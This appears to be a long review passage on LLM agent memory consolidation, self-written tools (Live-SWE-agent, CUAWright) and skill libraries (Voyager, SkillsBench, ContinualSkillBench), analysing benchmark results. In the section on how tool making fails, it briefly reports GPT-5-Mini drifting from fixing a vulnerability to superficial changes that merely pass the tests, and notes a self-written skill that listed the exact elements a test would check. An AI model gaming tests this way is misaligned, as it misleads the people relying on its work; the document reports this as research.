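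GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then gave it the same puzzles one at a time with their correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19. The paper's abstract gives about 54% as the failure rate, but the count and the main text show that this is the success rate. When GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions in one step, it still solved at least 18.

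The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage. A model that solves a puzzle once will not necessarily solve it again, and the repeated tests include no new score for these 19 puzzles without memory. Over ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 55.8% with step-by-step updates and 70.0% with one-step consolidation, so the memory written in one step did much worse than it had the first time. The difference between the two methods shrank from at least 42 percentage points to 14.

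A larger set of 33 puzzles gives better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues also report ten runs without memory for these. Accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. Although accuracy changed little after one pass, GPT-5.4 failed eleven of the puzzles in all ten runs, which means it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons in its memory seem to have made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

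The same thing happened in more ordinary tasks, such as shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. An agent with workflows extracted from 8 examples had a success rate of 0.64, but with workflows from 128 examples the rate fell to 0.20, the same as without memory. One of the stored workflows led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and removing that workflow raised the pass rate.

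In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a set of lessons from 768 successful attempts, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons and 22 with the final ones, against 19 without memory. Such a weak reviser might be to blame here. Zhang and colleagues therefore also let stronger models manage their own memory on the grid puzzles, in a coding harness that allowed them to inspect, change or delete anything:

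| Model | Without memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, so the paper's caption is wrong to say that every model fell to or below that score. The test had only 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's rise from 78% to 80% is one extra puzzle. Choosing the best of several scores also favors lucky ones, which makes any later fall look bigger. Comparing the last column with the score without memory avoids this problem. The differences are −10, +8, 0 and −10 points, so the memory gave no dependable benefit after 400 steps. A tester can't assume that an agent with more accumulated experience is more capable.

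Seven published memory systems also declined from their best scores in at least one setting. The declines were smaller with a stronger model. On AppWorld they averaged 20 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 with Claude Sonnet 5, and on WebShop they averaged about 13 and 3 points, respectively. Text length doesn't explain the decline, because padding the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

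### Three ways consolidation goes wrong

A model can group experiences that don't belong together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one memory contained a single strategy: treat the largest object as a frame, delete the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a program that was right on all ten test grids, but with the memory, its program looked for a frame, deleted nearly everything and got none right.

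GPT-5.4 can tell the types of puzzle apart if it sees enough examples. When Zhang and colleagues let it keep examples without summarising them, it built a collection that covered all six types, but this took 568 examples. An agent that had to write lessons after every eight examples often merged different types before it had seen enough of them.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. By the end of the ALFWorld run, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The memory had also lost earlier advice that an agent can cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it into the fridge or sink. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details summarisation drift, and gives the example of an instruction never to call a production database directly, which could survive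 one summary and vanish by the third. Summaries can also drop details such as names and dates. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a summary can lose the exact identifier an agent will need and still do well on general tests of recall.

A lesson can go out of date even if it was saved with the conditions under which it applies. For example, a note about the price column may no longer be correct after the database migration. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from storing and retrieving lessons.

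The third problem arises when an agent sees too little variety. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one type, it continued to do well on exactly those puzzles but failed on simple variations. ACE also produced narrow advice in ALFWorld, including an entry that applied only to cooling a mug in a fridge and putting it into an already open cabinet. Without correct solutions to learn from, an agent can also write down something that worked by luck. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that memories of experience may overfit to such successes.

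These errors accumulate because each update starts from the results of earlier ones. To find out which part of the update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change while it processed 400 examples one at a time:

| What the model may do with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
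| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the full examples | 76.6% |

Without any memory the score was 38.6%, so the usual method, which rewrites entries, still helped slightly in this test, though it gained less than 5 of the 38 points that the examples could provide. Deleting entries did no harm, but rewriting them did, as did letting old lessons influence new ones, at least when updates were frequent. With eight examples per update, hiding the earlier entries no longer helped, and the memory filled with duplicates until it exceeded the context window. The three middle rows have no margins of error, so the order of the two best restricted methods is uncertain.

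### Why full records did better

To store a lesson, an agent has to generalize from its experience before it knows what the next task will be. If it keeps full examples instead, it can wait until the new task arrives, then use in-context learning to compare that task with the old ones and find what they have in common. Each example also includes the circumstances in which it worked, so the agent is less likely to apply it where it doesn't fit.

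Zhang and colleagues compared stored attempts with three of the systems that extract lessons from them. The table shows two of the models they tested; a dash marks a system without a comparable result:

| Task | Model | No memory | All attempts | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
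| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 47 | – | 23 | – |
| WebShop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 59 | – | 32 | – |

In seven of the study's ten combinations of task and model, loading every stored attempt beat the best lesson-writing system. ACE won twice on AppWorld, once with the help of correct answers, and AWM won once on WebShop. A model had already summarised each stored attempt to save space, but unlike the lessons, these summaries did not merge information from different attempts. The results are therefore stronger evidence against combining experiences than against summarising them.

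The researchers also let agents choose whether to keep an example, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The agents quickly filled their store of examples and wrote few lessons. Using only the lessons, they solved puzzles no better than they did without memory, while the examples alone produced nearly all of the gain from memory.

A long-running agent can't rely on full records alone, because it will eventually have more of them than it can read. Du cites MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark in which tasks depend on earlier sessions. Agents that actively managed their memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with about 45% for agents that relied only on a long context.

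### Would better control of consolidation stop the decline?

The trouble may come from rewriting too early and too often, in which case more careful consolidation could fix it. Waiting for more evidence before each update helps. In ten-run tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% after 400 steps when it had to update its lessons after every example, and 59.0% when it did so after every 32. With 32 examples at a time, its score at step 400 was also no lower than at step 100. However, 59.0% is still well below the 76.6% it reached with full examples.

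Letting the model decide when to consolidate was less successful. It scored 49.0% when it could choose after every example, somewhat better than when it had to consolidate each time. With eight examples at a time, it scored 39.8% when it could choose and 47.8% when it could not. Automatically optimizing the prompt for an agent whose memory had already deteriorated raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. Part of this recovery came from using the memory less, since the winning prompt told the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

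Newer designs keep the evidence behind each lesson. For each attempt, Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace stores up to three lessons, a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons. If one lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed attempt, the agent can open the record and check. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, and finished the task.

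WikiTrace averaged 90.2% on the tests where the agent without memory got 79.5%. A version with the same lessons but no access to the records got 87.0%, so most of the improvement came from the lessons. Unlike ExpeL, neither version merges or edits a lesson after writing it, which fits the evidence that rewriting does harm. Both also show the agent every lesson at once, while ReasoningBank retrieves only a few, and this may explain some of their advantage over ReasoningBank. The main benefits of access to the records were fewer failures on previously solved tasks, which fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and more help on hard tasks, where the agent opened records twice as often as on easy ones.

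AdMem instead tracks whether each stored piece of advice works. Before every action, the agent has to state what it expects to happen. A second model, the critic, compares the outcome with that expectation, gives the action a score of 0 or 1 and writes a new entry. Each entry has a utility v between 0 and 1, and a similarity s measures how closely its original situation matches the present one. Wang and colleagues assume that an action succeeds if at least one of the retrieved entries helps or if it would have succeeded anyway, which has probability p₀:

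P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀) ∏ᵢ (1 − vᵢsᵢ)

Suppose p₀ is 0.3 and the agent retrieves one entry with similarity s = 0.8. A new entry starts with v = 1, so the predicted chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 86%. If the action fails, the system lowers v. Once v falls to 0.25, the prediction is 44%. Because the system ranks entries by v × s, it gradually stops retrieving bad advice, and it deletes entries that it rarely retrieves. Similarity also restores some of the information about when advice applies, which a general lesson would lose.

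With AdMem, the agent solved 441 of the 707 tasks, 53 more than without memory. Two of the eight domains, planning puzzles and ALFWorld, account for 45 of the extra successes. The agent did slightly worse with AdMem in WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. AdMem also gave the agent planning tools that it lacked in the runs without memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. When Wang and colleagues removed these planning tools and kept the stored advice, the agent solved only half as many text-adventure games as it did without memory.

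Other systems address particular causes of the decline. *Hippo* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task, stores each decision with the conditions in which to use it, and leaves unaffected entries unchanged. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lets an agent revise its notes but not the recorded history behind them. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests whether the model answers questions about a fact consistently before storing it. In tests on conversations, this reduced contamination of memory with false facts by 20% to 62%. Some errors will still pass because a model can be consistently wrong.

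There is some evidence that an agent can safely keep revising its notes if it also keeps the original records. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, a system in which an agent keeps reorganising its notes on a long series of conversations while the conversations themselves stay unchanged. The agent answered 89.0% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same model reading the whole history. Removing the original conversations reduced accuracy more than removing the notes. But these questions test whether an agent can find what someone said, which is easier to check against a record than advice on how to act.

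The newest results don't settle whether a memory that stores advice on how to act keeps making an agent better. Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from 38 to 54 practice tasks, and froze it before the test, so WikiTrace has not been tested over the hundreds of updates that degraded the memories in the grid puzzles. AdMem updated its memory as it worked, but its totals don't show whether it did better on late tasks than on early ones. A direct test would run both systems for several hundred updates and compare them at intervals with the same agent starting fresh. WikiTrace would also reach a practical limit in such a test, because it never deletes a lesson and puts all of them into the agent's first prompt.

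## What does an agent gain by writing its own tools during a task?

Dynamic Cheatsheet's gain on the Game of 24, the largest among the memory systems described above, came from a saved program rather than a written lesson. A program runs the same way every time, whereas a model has to interpret a written lesson at each reading and may interpret it differently. An agent with a command shell can write such a program in the middle of a task and run it in the next turn.

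### Why a program helps a frozen model

A model that converts forty prices from cents to dollars by writing out the arithmetic may get one wrong, because it samples its output anew each time. A function that divides by 100 returns the same result for the same input. Code can also do work that a model cannot do reliably in words. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a function for puzzles that give a few clues about the order of five objects. The function checks all 120 possible orders against the clues, while a model reasoning in text would probably skip some.

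A program also takes up less of the context window than a written procedure. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SkillSmith* that a model must read a whole procedure to follow it, but needs only a short description of a tool to call it. In their example, a tool that extracts tables from documents shifts the data by one column when headers are merged. Three written skills that relied on the tool each acquired their own correction for this error. The corrections took up context, and the model had to apply them correctly every time, whereas one fix in the tool's code would have replaced all three.

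The saving is smaller at first for a tool the agent has just written, because its code is still in the context. Once the harness compacts the context, the summary needs to keep only the file's name and how to call it. Compaction doesn't change the file itself, though it may change a lesson kept only in the summary.

### When a tool pays for itself

Let C be the number of tokens an agent spends on writing and testing a tool, and d the number it saves each time it uses the tool instead of doing the step by hand. The tool has paid for itself after

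C / d uses.

Suppose the database agent often needs an average price in dollars for one product group. Without a tool, this takes 900 tokens of queries and results. With a tool, it takes 150, so d is 750. If the agent spends 1,800 tokens writing the tool and 1,200 testing it, C is 3,000 and the tool breaks even at the fourth use. After twenty uses, it has saved a net 12,000 tokens.

But the tool may be wrong. Suppose this has probability q, and that the agent notices the error only after n uses and then redoes every step by hand, at h tokens each. The expected saving is

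n(d − qh) − C

and the tool breaks even after C / (d − qh) uses. If a 10% chance of error remains after testing, each use saves 750 − 90 = 660 tokens on average, so the tool pays for itself by the fifth use. An agent that skips the test lowers C to 1,800, but suppose q then rises to 50%. Each use now saves only 300 tokens on average, and the tool breaks even at the sixth use. After twenty uses, the expected saving is 4,200 tokens for the untested tool and 10,200 for the tested one. If q were above d/h, which is 83% here, the tool would lose tokens however often the agent used it.

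This calculation leaves out errors the agent never notices, which add no tokens but produce wrong answers. It also counts each token once, although the model rereads its history at every turn, so tokens the agent uses or saves early in a run matter more. And it doesn't apply to a tool that lets the agent do something it couldn't do by hand. Such a tool may be worth writing even for a single use.

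### Early tool makers

Cai and colleagues designed their system to spread the cost of making a tool over many uses. GPT-4 wrote a function from three examples of a task and tests for it from three more. If the function passed, the system gave it, with examples of how to call it, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker model, which used it on 240 test questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well with these tools as GPT-4 did when it made and used them itself, at a much lower cost. Most of the difficulty was evidently in writing the function, so a weaker model could benefit from a stronger model's work.

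*CREATOR* (2023) instead had a model write a tool for each question. To solve a problem with three unknowns, the model first wrote a general solver for three equations, then decided how to apply it to the numbers in the question, ran the code and corrected any errors. Because each tool is used for only one question, writing it can't save work on later ones, so the benefit has to come from better answers. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey, considers whether such improvements are worth the extra computation.

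### How Live-SWE-agent works

Later agents write tools for a single long task, where they can use the same tool repeatedly. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, tested this on software maintenance. The agent receives a software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Xia and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command shell. It allows the agent up to 250 steps and $3 per problem.

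They kept the harness's loop as it was and changed only the text the model reads. The first prompt now explains how to write a tool in Python and run it from the shell. It recommends making at least a simple editing tool and says tools need not be general. After each command, the harness adds a reminder to the output for the model to look back at its work and "decide if there are any tools you can create to help you". If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model sees only the beginning and end of the output, with advice to narrow the search or write a tool that displays fewer lines.

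One problem came from Open Library, a book-cataloguing project. Its test data included records in MARC, a library format sometimes stored as binary files, which basic shell commands can't display usefully. The agent wrote a script that loads a MARC file with the project's own code and prints the fields related to language. It could immediately run the script on the test records, both to understand the problem and to check a possible fix. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent could not have prepared this tool at the start, because the need for it became clear only during the work.

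Other tools were more general. One edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't there. The standard shell command for this, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent can wrongly think it has made a fix. A search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after twenty matches to save context. For a project in the Go programming language, the agent wrote a small analyser that finds definitions, references and imports, and then solved a problem that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

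Xia and colleagues describe this as an agent evolving its own scaffold while it works, although the agent only adds scripts and the harness code stays the same. The agent loses these scripts at the end of each problem.

### How much of the score comes from the tools?

With Gemini 3 Pro as its model, Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. At the time, this was higher than any other agent's published result. But Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 74.2% on the plain harness, so the change added 3.2 points, or 16 problems. The results for other models are similar:

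| Model | Plain harness | Live-SWE-agent | Difference (points) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +3.2 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | +3.4 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | +4.8 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +3.2 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The agent attempted each problem once, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so none of these differences is convincing alone. All four are in the same direction, which is better evidence of a small gain. The comparison also measures the effect of encouraging an agent to write tools rather than the effect of being able to write them, because an agent on the plain harness also has a shell and can write scripts.

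Xia and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 50 of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Set-up | Problems solved | Tools per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0 |
| Tool instructions in the first prompt only | 32 of 50 (64%) | 2.92 |
| Tool instructions and a reminder after every step | 38 of 50 (76%) | 3.28 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the reminder leads the agent to write tools that suit the particular problem. That may be right, but the agent was already writing nearly three tools per problem without the reminder, and those tools helped it solve only one more problem. Adding the reminder led to few extra tools but six more solved problems. The reminder also makes the model review its earlier steps after almost every command, which could help even if the model never wrote a tool. A run with a reminder to review its work, but no mention of tools,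 would separate these explanations, and they don't report one. The 14-point gain on this subset is about three times the same model's gain on all 500 problems.

Weaker models had trouble with the extra instructions. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14%. It failed to understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini fell from 60% to 58%, while GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%. Xia and colleagues expect stronger models to gain more, but the full results support this only weakly. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-Mini both gained 3.2 points, equal to 12% of the problems Gemini 3 Pro had left to solve and 8% of those GPT-5-Mini had left.

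SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI reported in a February 2026 audit that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These flaws affect the two agent versions' scores more than the difference between them, because both versions faced the same tests. The flaws could still make the gain from tools look too small, since a model that remembers a solution doesn't need a tool, and a faulty test can reject a fix that a tool helped to find.

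On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems in four programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% with Live-SWE-agent and 43.6% with SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a harness of nearly 7,000 lines, with tools people wrote for viewing and editing files. The difference is too small to show that the agent's own tools are better, but they seem to be about as good. So an agent that starts with only a shell can make up for some missing tools by writing its own.

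In some work, lessons from experience may help an agent more than tools it writes itself. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repair Experience*, built EvoRepair, an agent that fixes security vulnerabilities using a shell and a store of lessons from earlier repairs. It fixed 90.5% of the vulnerabilities in two benchmarks, about 7 percentage points more than Live-SWE-agent. But EvoRepair also retries the vulnerabilities it failed to fix, using new lessons, so repeated attempts may account for part of its lead.

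### Tool making in newer agents

Tool making is now common in agents that operate a whole computer. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a terminal and a folder for its files, and tested it on 105 desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The agent saved at least one program in 89 tasks, and 776 programs in total. In one task, it had to find medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture and extracted the information at once, so it didn't have to open them one by one.

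The agent ran only 192 of the 776 programs, or 25%, more than once. By the break-even calculation, each of the others had to save at least as much effort in a single use as it took to write. Some probably did, like the one that combined the images. Others may have been ordinary commands that the agent saved in a file, which takes little more effort than typing them directly.

To test how much the file system matters, Lu and colleagues instructed the agent not to create or change files through terminal commands. Its average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and the share of tasks it finished completely fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. The effect is much larger than in Live-SWE-agent, but it doesn't measure tool making alone, because the restricted agent also couldn't keep notes in files or edit a document directly, and had to make its changes by mouse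 and keyboard in the application's window.

Some systems maintain their tools in a separate step. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, first checks which tools a task requires. It then writes and tests the missing ones, runs the task and evaluates the solution. Coding agents carry out these stages in a shared workspace, so a later stage can repair a faulty tool from an earlier one. A separate component organizes the growing set of tools. The system in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) also creates tools when a task calls for them, but merges similar tools and removes poor ones between tasks. Merging matters most if the agent keeps its tools for later tasks, as the Minecraft agent Voyager did with its code library.

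### How tool making fails

An agent may trust a tool that it hasn't tested well. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write sets of tools, including the design of their inputs and outputs, from a general description of what users needed. The researchers then ran hidden tests that included invalid and extreme inputs. When GPT-5.1 wrote its tools in one attempt, 16% of them passed the strict tests, compared with 25% when it could run and repair its code for up to ten steps. Gemini 3 Flash improved more, from 4% to 26%. The 26% is from the paper's results table and is in line with the other models, but the paper's text gives 73%.

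Running the code mostly removed the obvious faults. The share of Gemini 3 Flash's tool sets that started and responded rose from 14% to 98%, yet about three quarters of its tools still failed the strict tests. These failure rates are probably higher than they would be for an agent that writes tools for its own use. Such an agent knows which inputs it chose, whereas a tool could fail the hidden tests merely because its design differed from the one the researchers expected.

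Failed scripts can also lead an agent away from its task. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5-Mini, without stored lessons, ran into problems with its environment while fixing a vulnerability. It wrote one faulty script after another and gradually shifted from fixing the vulnerability to making superficial changes that would pass the tests.

Needless tools are a less serious mistake, though they add up over a long run. Live-SWE-agent's instructions encourage this by recommending an editing tool for every problem, even one that needs a single changed line. Xia, Wang and colleagues themselves warn that too many tools can overwhelm and mislead an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that new tools can make an agent more brittle if nobody validates them or if they interfere with how it chooses among tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for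 Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, a system called KTCE that records how often each tool is used and how often it succeeds. KTCE deletes tools that do badly on these measures and rewrites others that fail too often, but it does this on practice problems, before the real work begins.

A tool can also fit only the case the agent wrote it for. The MARC script is useless outside library catalogues, which does no harm if the agent discards it after one problem. But a tool that still runs after the case changes can mislead the agent. Live-SWE-agent's search tool skips hidden folders, so if the cause of a problem were in one of them, the agent would get an empty result and might conclude that the code it wanted didn't exist. A function that reads the database's old price column would go out of date at the migration, just as a note about that column would. A model that wrote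 a new query for each question might come across the new column, but an agent that calls its old function has no reason to look for it.

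## Are the skills that agents write for themselves worth keeping?

Live-SWE-agent loses its scripts at the end of each problem. If it kept them, with a note on when to use each one, it would have a library of skills and might get better with every problem. But a library can fill up with procedures that are wrong, too narrow to use again, or hard to find.

### The life of a skill

Suppose the database agent has just counted the verified purchases in one product group. It can propose a skill for similar counts while the record of what worked is still in its context. A careful agent would then test the skill on a question it has already answered. If the skill passes, the harness stores it, usually as a folder of files with a name and a one-line description.

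A skill has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Harnesses commonly show the model only each skill's name and description, and the model opens the full instructions if the description seems to fit. Choosing the right skill is hard because two skills can share a vocabulary but do different things. *Memento-Skills* compares three ways of choosing a skill for 140 invented requests. Word matching ranked the right skill first 32% of the time. A general text-similarity model did so 54% of the time, and a version trained to predict which skill would work did so 60% of the time. On real tasks, however, the two models led to almost the same success rate, 79% and 80% respectively.

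An agent can revise a skill that fails and should retire one that keeps failing. The break-even rule for tools also applies to skills, except that the uses come from later tasks, so the effort of writing a skill is wasted if the agent never retrieves it.

### Voyager's library

The best-known early skill library belonged to Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that uses a frozen GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. In Voyager's automatic curriculum, GPT-4 proposes a next task that should be just within reach, given what the agent owns, where it is and what it has already done. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game, reads any errors and tries again, for up to four rounds. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, explains what went wrong.

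Voyager stores only programs that pass this check. It indexes each program by a description of what it does, and for a new task it retrieves the five programs with the closest descriptions. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making an iron tool doesn't need to include the steps for smelting iron.

The researchers removed or replaced one part at a time and counted how many different items the agent obtained. The count fell by 93% with a random curriculum and by 73% without the self-check. Without the library, the agent kept up at first but then levelled off, probably because advanced items in the game require simpler ones.

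A second test isolates the library's effect better. The researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe, three times each. With its library, the agent succeeded in all twelve attempts and needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it failed once and needed about 26 to 36 rounds. So the library mostly reduced the prompting needed for tasks that the agent could usually complete without it.

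Minecraft is unusually well suited to saving skills. Its recipes never change, GPT-4 had read a lot about the game in training, and success is easy to check because the game reports exactly what the agent owns. Even so, the self-check sometimes failed, for example by failing to count a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

### Skills written before the work starts

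*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help in professional work. Its 84 tasks come from 11 fields and include comparing hedge funds' official filings and estimating flood risk from river data. A test script marks each result as a pass or a fail. Across seven combinations of model and harness and 7,308 runs, skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6% (the percentages are rounded).

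In five of the seven combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills. The average pass rate with these skills was 21.0%, compared with 22.3% without any. Human-written skills added 16.5 points in the same five combinations. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better with its own skills than with none, by 1.4 points.

In this experiment, the model wrote its skills before it attempted the task, so it had no failed attempt or feedback to learn from and could write down only what it already knew. Li and colleagues intended this condition to isolate the model's existing knowledge of a field. They found that the model often wrote vague advice, such as to use a particular data-processing library, without explaining how. The experiment shows that a model gains nothing on average by writing out what it already knows, but it doesn't test whether a model can write a good skill after attempting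 the task.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the revised *SkillsBench*, used 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, and got almost the same average gain from human-written skills, 16.6 points. They also changed how the model writes its own. In one session, an agent may inspect the task's files and write skills, but the prompt tells it not to solve the task. A new session then attempts the task with those skills. The results were worse than before:

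| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

It is unclear why self-written skills would lower scores by 8 to 12 points. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen because the conditions gave very different results, and found that in Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 runs never opened the skills. A skill that the agent never opens can't lower its score, so if these runs are typical, something else caused most of the drop in those two harnesses. The few missing runs would explain only about 1 point of the drop for Codex and 3 for Gemini CLI, even if every one counted as a failure.

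In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skills sometimes left no time for the task. In one case, the agent had already produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder, following the instruction not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

Some self-written skills misled the agent. One stated as fact that a 3D scan used millimetres and included a script to convert the units. The agent ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. But ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so even this error is debatable. The clearest success was unfair because the skill listed the exact page elements that the test would check.

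The 16.2-point figure for human-written skills also needs some caution. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, concludes that it may be an upper bound because the people who wrote the tasks had also written every skill the critique examined. The skill for hedge fund filings, for instance, has a script that compares exactly the two quarters in the task. The benchmark's skills also average 10.1 on the researchers' own 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. Jiang and colleagues want independent replication before anyone relies on the pattern. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which agents choose from an installed library and may also have memories of earlier work, but so far it describes only the design and the tasks.

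Still, the benchmark shows that frozen models can use procedures they don't come up with themselves. On the flood-risk task, agents without skills tried improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the standard method and the function calls for it, they passed 68.5% of the time. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, human-written skills added 18.9 points on average. An evaluator who only asks a model to write down its own procedures could therefore miss much of what the model could do with an expert's instructions.

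A larger skill library may not be better. In the revised benchmark, skills raised scores by 18 or 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, and by 10 points on tasks that came with four or more. The tasks differed across these groups, so the number of skills may not explain the gap. But an agent that adds a skill after every task will soon have more than four.

### Learning skills over a hundred tasks

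*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests skills that agents write after they have done some work. It arranges 500 tasks from existing benchmarks into five streams of 100, in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks get harder along each stream, and later ones often reuse earlier procedures. In finance, for example, an early task is to find a company's cash holdings in a table, while a late one is to calculate its cost of capital, which requires several such lookups and a formula.

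After each task, the agent sees its score and the evaluator's feedback, and the harness prompts it to update its library. The harness includes instructions for creating and modifying skills but not for deleting them. As a control, the same model did every task from a fresh start.

The researchers report two scores, both from 0 to 1. The raw reward averages all 100 tasks. The normalised reward includes only the tasks on which the agent gave a valid answer in both conditions. It is unrelated to the normalised gain in Continual Learning Bench. Across three models and five fields, working in sequence raised the normalised reward in 14 of 15 comparisons and the raw reward in 13. The average gain was 0.078 for the normalised reward and 0.071 for the raw reward. The researchers give no margins of error, and one of the gains is only 0.007, so the averages are better evidence than the count of 14.

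An agent that works in sequence has its history and the feedback as well as its skills. To separate these, Guan and colleagues had agents keep the history and feedback without writing any skills. They did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare:

| What the agent keeps from earlier tasks | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
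| History, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, the library brought no benefit. One possible reason is that the tasks had too little in common, although the researchers estimate that about 70% of them needed at least one core procedure that had come up earlier in the stream. Still, earlier tasks covered only about 36% of the core procedures that an average task required.

A better explanation is that the skills added little to the history, because an agent that can look up how it solved a similar task doesn't also need a written procedure. A skill library would matter more once the history no longer fit in the context window. The benchmark doesn't test this, since no agent keeps its skills and loses its history. Repeated rewriting might also have degraded the library, as it does other distilled lessons.

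GPT-4o, the weaker model, stored 384 skills across the five streams, compared with 205 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it used its skills less often. It tended to save a new, narrow skill instead of improving an old one. One of its skills was a short function that selects trading data between two dates, which a model could easily write again. When Guan and colleagues had another model grade the skills, GPT-4o's averaged 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's averaged 7.94.

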